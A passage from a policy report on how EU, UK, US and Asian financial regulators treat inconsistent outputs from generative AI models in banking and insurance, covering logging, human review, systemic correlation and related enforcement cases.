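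Under the Consumer Duty, which is binding, variation matters only when it affects customers. An insurer's chatbot could explain the same exclusion in 50 ways if all 50 were accurate and clear. But if it wrongly told one customer in 50 that their policy covered flood damage, the insurer could be in breach even if it had logged every conversation.

For banks in the European Union, the most relevant wording is in Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The phrase "in those respects" limits the consistency requirement to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a model whose wording changes while its accuracy stays steady could still comply. A credit model that recommends opposite outcomes for the same file would be less likely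 to comply, particularly with the robustness requirement. These duties will not apply to credit assessment until December 2027.

In November 2025 the European Banking Authority published a comparison of the AI Act with EU banking and payments law. The authority found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. Banks therefore have to combine the AI Act's duties with existing rules on governance, credit and outsourcing.

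The EU's insurance authority went further in its August 2025 opinion on AI governance, addressed to national supervisors. It expects insurers to keep records of their training and testing data and modelling methods so that others can reproduce and trace them. This again concerns replication, and an insurer that rents its model can meet the expectation only for its own test files, prompts and methods.

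By the autumn of 2026, the most urgent work at the Bank of England and the European Central Bank concerned failures much larger than inconsistent model outputs. Anand and colleagues report that both were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they feared that advances in AI could disrupt markets sooner than expected. A senior executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months.

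The table sorts the main documents by approach.

| Authority and document | Approach | Legal force | Bearing on variable output and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banking agencies, SR 26-2 (April 2026) | Excludes generative AI | Not enforceable | Leaves banks to choose their own controls |
| OCC, examiner framework (November 2026) | Adapts existing practice | Resource for examiners | Accepts non-determinism as a reason to adapt validation, and covers documentation and auditability |
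| Hong Kong's securities regulator, circular (November 2024) | Specific duties | Expectations for licensed firms | Asks for tests with reworded prompts in high-risk uses |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore, information paper (December 2024) | Adapts existing practice | Good practice only | Lists reproducibility and auditability as standards for development |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore, draft guidelines (November 2025) | Specific guidance | Proposal for consultation | Proposes testing, monitoring and control of changes |
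| Financial Conduct Authority, existing rules | Adapts existing rules | Binding | Judges the outcomes for customers |
| European Union, AI Act | Specific duties | Binding, from December 2027 for credit assessment | Asks for consistent accuracy and robustness, and automatic logs |
| EU insurance authority, opinion (August 2025) | Adapts existing rules | Addressed to national supervisors | Asks for records that make data and methods reproducible |

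### Is human review a good safeguard?

Several of these texts rely on a person to catch the model's errors. The OCC's framework, as summarized by Morrison Foerster, distinguishes two arrangements. A human in the loop, like the loan officer in the running example, reviews and approves an output before the firm uses it. A human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

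Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that senior executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board doubt that human review is enough and consider overall accountability more important. A firm could follow their view by naming one executive who answers for the whole memo system, including how often its memos are wrong and whether officers have time to check them.

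A bank could say that a person had approved every decision whether its officers caught most errors or only a few. Suppose 5% of the 100,000 memos it produces each year contain a wrong figure. If officers catch 80% of those errors, 1,000 get through. If they come to trust the memos and catch only 20%, 4,000 get through.

Another weakness of human review is that a single memo from a sampled model doesn't show the officer how consistently the model would make the same recommendation. Running the file five times and showing how many runs recommended approval would cost 37 cents at the earlier price. An officer who saw three approvals and two refusals would have a reason to check the payslips.

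The Financial Stability Board cannot make binding rules, and its published work on AI is mainly about the financial system as a whole. Its November 2024 report named dependence on a few suppliers and greater correlation between firms among the main vulnerabilities. Its October 2025 report on how authorities can monitor AI adoption covered suppliers in detail. For the system as a whole, identical outputs can be dangerous. If 20 asset managers ask the same model about the same bad news and all receive a recommendation to sell, prices could fall further than if the recommendations had differed. Sampling wouldn't remove this risk, because a model that recommends selling on 95% of runs would still give about 19 of the 20 managers the same recommendation.

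### The dispute over regulatory silence

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues against the American exclusion. It accepts that the 2011 guidance was a poor fit for language models and that applying it rigidly was slowing their adoption, but objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank monitors and tests its generative models and who challenges them independently, yet the bank has no agreed standard to prepare for.

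The old guidance suited random methods better than this criticism allows, since it covered value-at-risk. But the concern that examiners will improvise is reasonable. One examiner might accept that the decision stayed the same across 300 reruns, while another might ask why the memos weren't identical. Two banks with the same system could then get different verdicts. Kahneman and colleagues found the same kind of inconsistency among underwriters.

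The piece also raises concerns about agents that pass work to each other. One agent's output becomes the next one's input, so variation accumulates in the same way. If five agents work in sequence and each makes its usual choice on 95% of runs, the whole sequence follows its usual path on only 77% of runs, assuming the choices are independent. A bank that validated each agent separately could easily overlook this.

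The main reply is that a fixed rule would soon be out of date. The earlier American Banker opinion piece on regulatory silence argued that full validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" when vendors keep updating their models and staff keep finding new uses for them. It added that not using AI is also risky for a bank. If its validation process is too slow to approve a defensive security tool, attackers who face no such process have an advantage.

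Changes in vendors' settings support this reply. In early 2024, a supervisor who wanted repeatable output might have told banks to set the temperature to zero and fix the seed. By late 2026, a bank couldn't have followed that rule with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because neither accepts a custom temperature. The bank would have had to use older or weaker models, or apply for an exemption.

But Hong Kong's duty to test reworded prompts dates from the same period and still works, since a bank can reword a prompt whatever settings the vendor offers. The argument about speed is therefore a much stronger objection to rules that prescribe a technique than to rules about what a firm must find out. A supervisor could tell banks to measure how often a rerun changes a decision and to set a limit in advance. Such a rule would settle the question about identical memos without mentioning temperature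 or seeds.

Others think examiners already have what they need. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, acknowledges that federal guidance has stopped short of rules but argues that existing tools can help keep these systems safe. The OCC's November framework, published six weeks later, takes a similar approach. It gives OCC examiners a common set of topics, which should reduce improvisation, but they must still judge how much variation is too much. The framework also doesn't apply to banks that other agencies examine.

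In January 2026, Britain's House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI in finance. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who is accountable for the harm it causes. Such guidance wouldn't need to prescribe any particular technology.

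### Enforcement so far

No financial supervisor is publicly known to have brought an enforcement case over a generative model giving different answers to the same request. This is only weak evidence that supervisors don't object to this variation, because American examination findings are generally confidential, few firms let generative models decide anything about customers, and a customer who receives one answer rarely learns that the model could have given another.

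The enforcement cases closest to the problem of sampling variability concern other failings. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that its AI underwriting put some groups at risk of unfair treatment and that it had sent inaccurate refusal notices. Both alleged problems could have arisen with a deterministic model.

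A case about conventional trading models is more relevant to changing outputs. In January 2025 the investment firm Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed for years to address known weaknesses in its models. An employee had altered models without authorization, which changed the investment decisions for clients' accounts. In this report's terms, this was a version change, and the SEC was concerned that the firm had failed to control it.

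Missing records have cost firms far more. Between 2021 and 2024, the SEC imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on firms that failed to preserve business messages their staff sent by text and private apps. A broker that kept no copies of the messages a model wrote to its clients would be in a similar position, even if every client received the same words.
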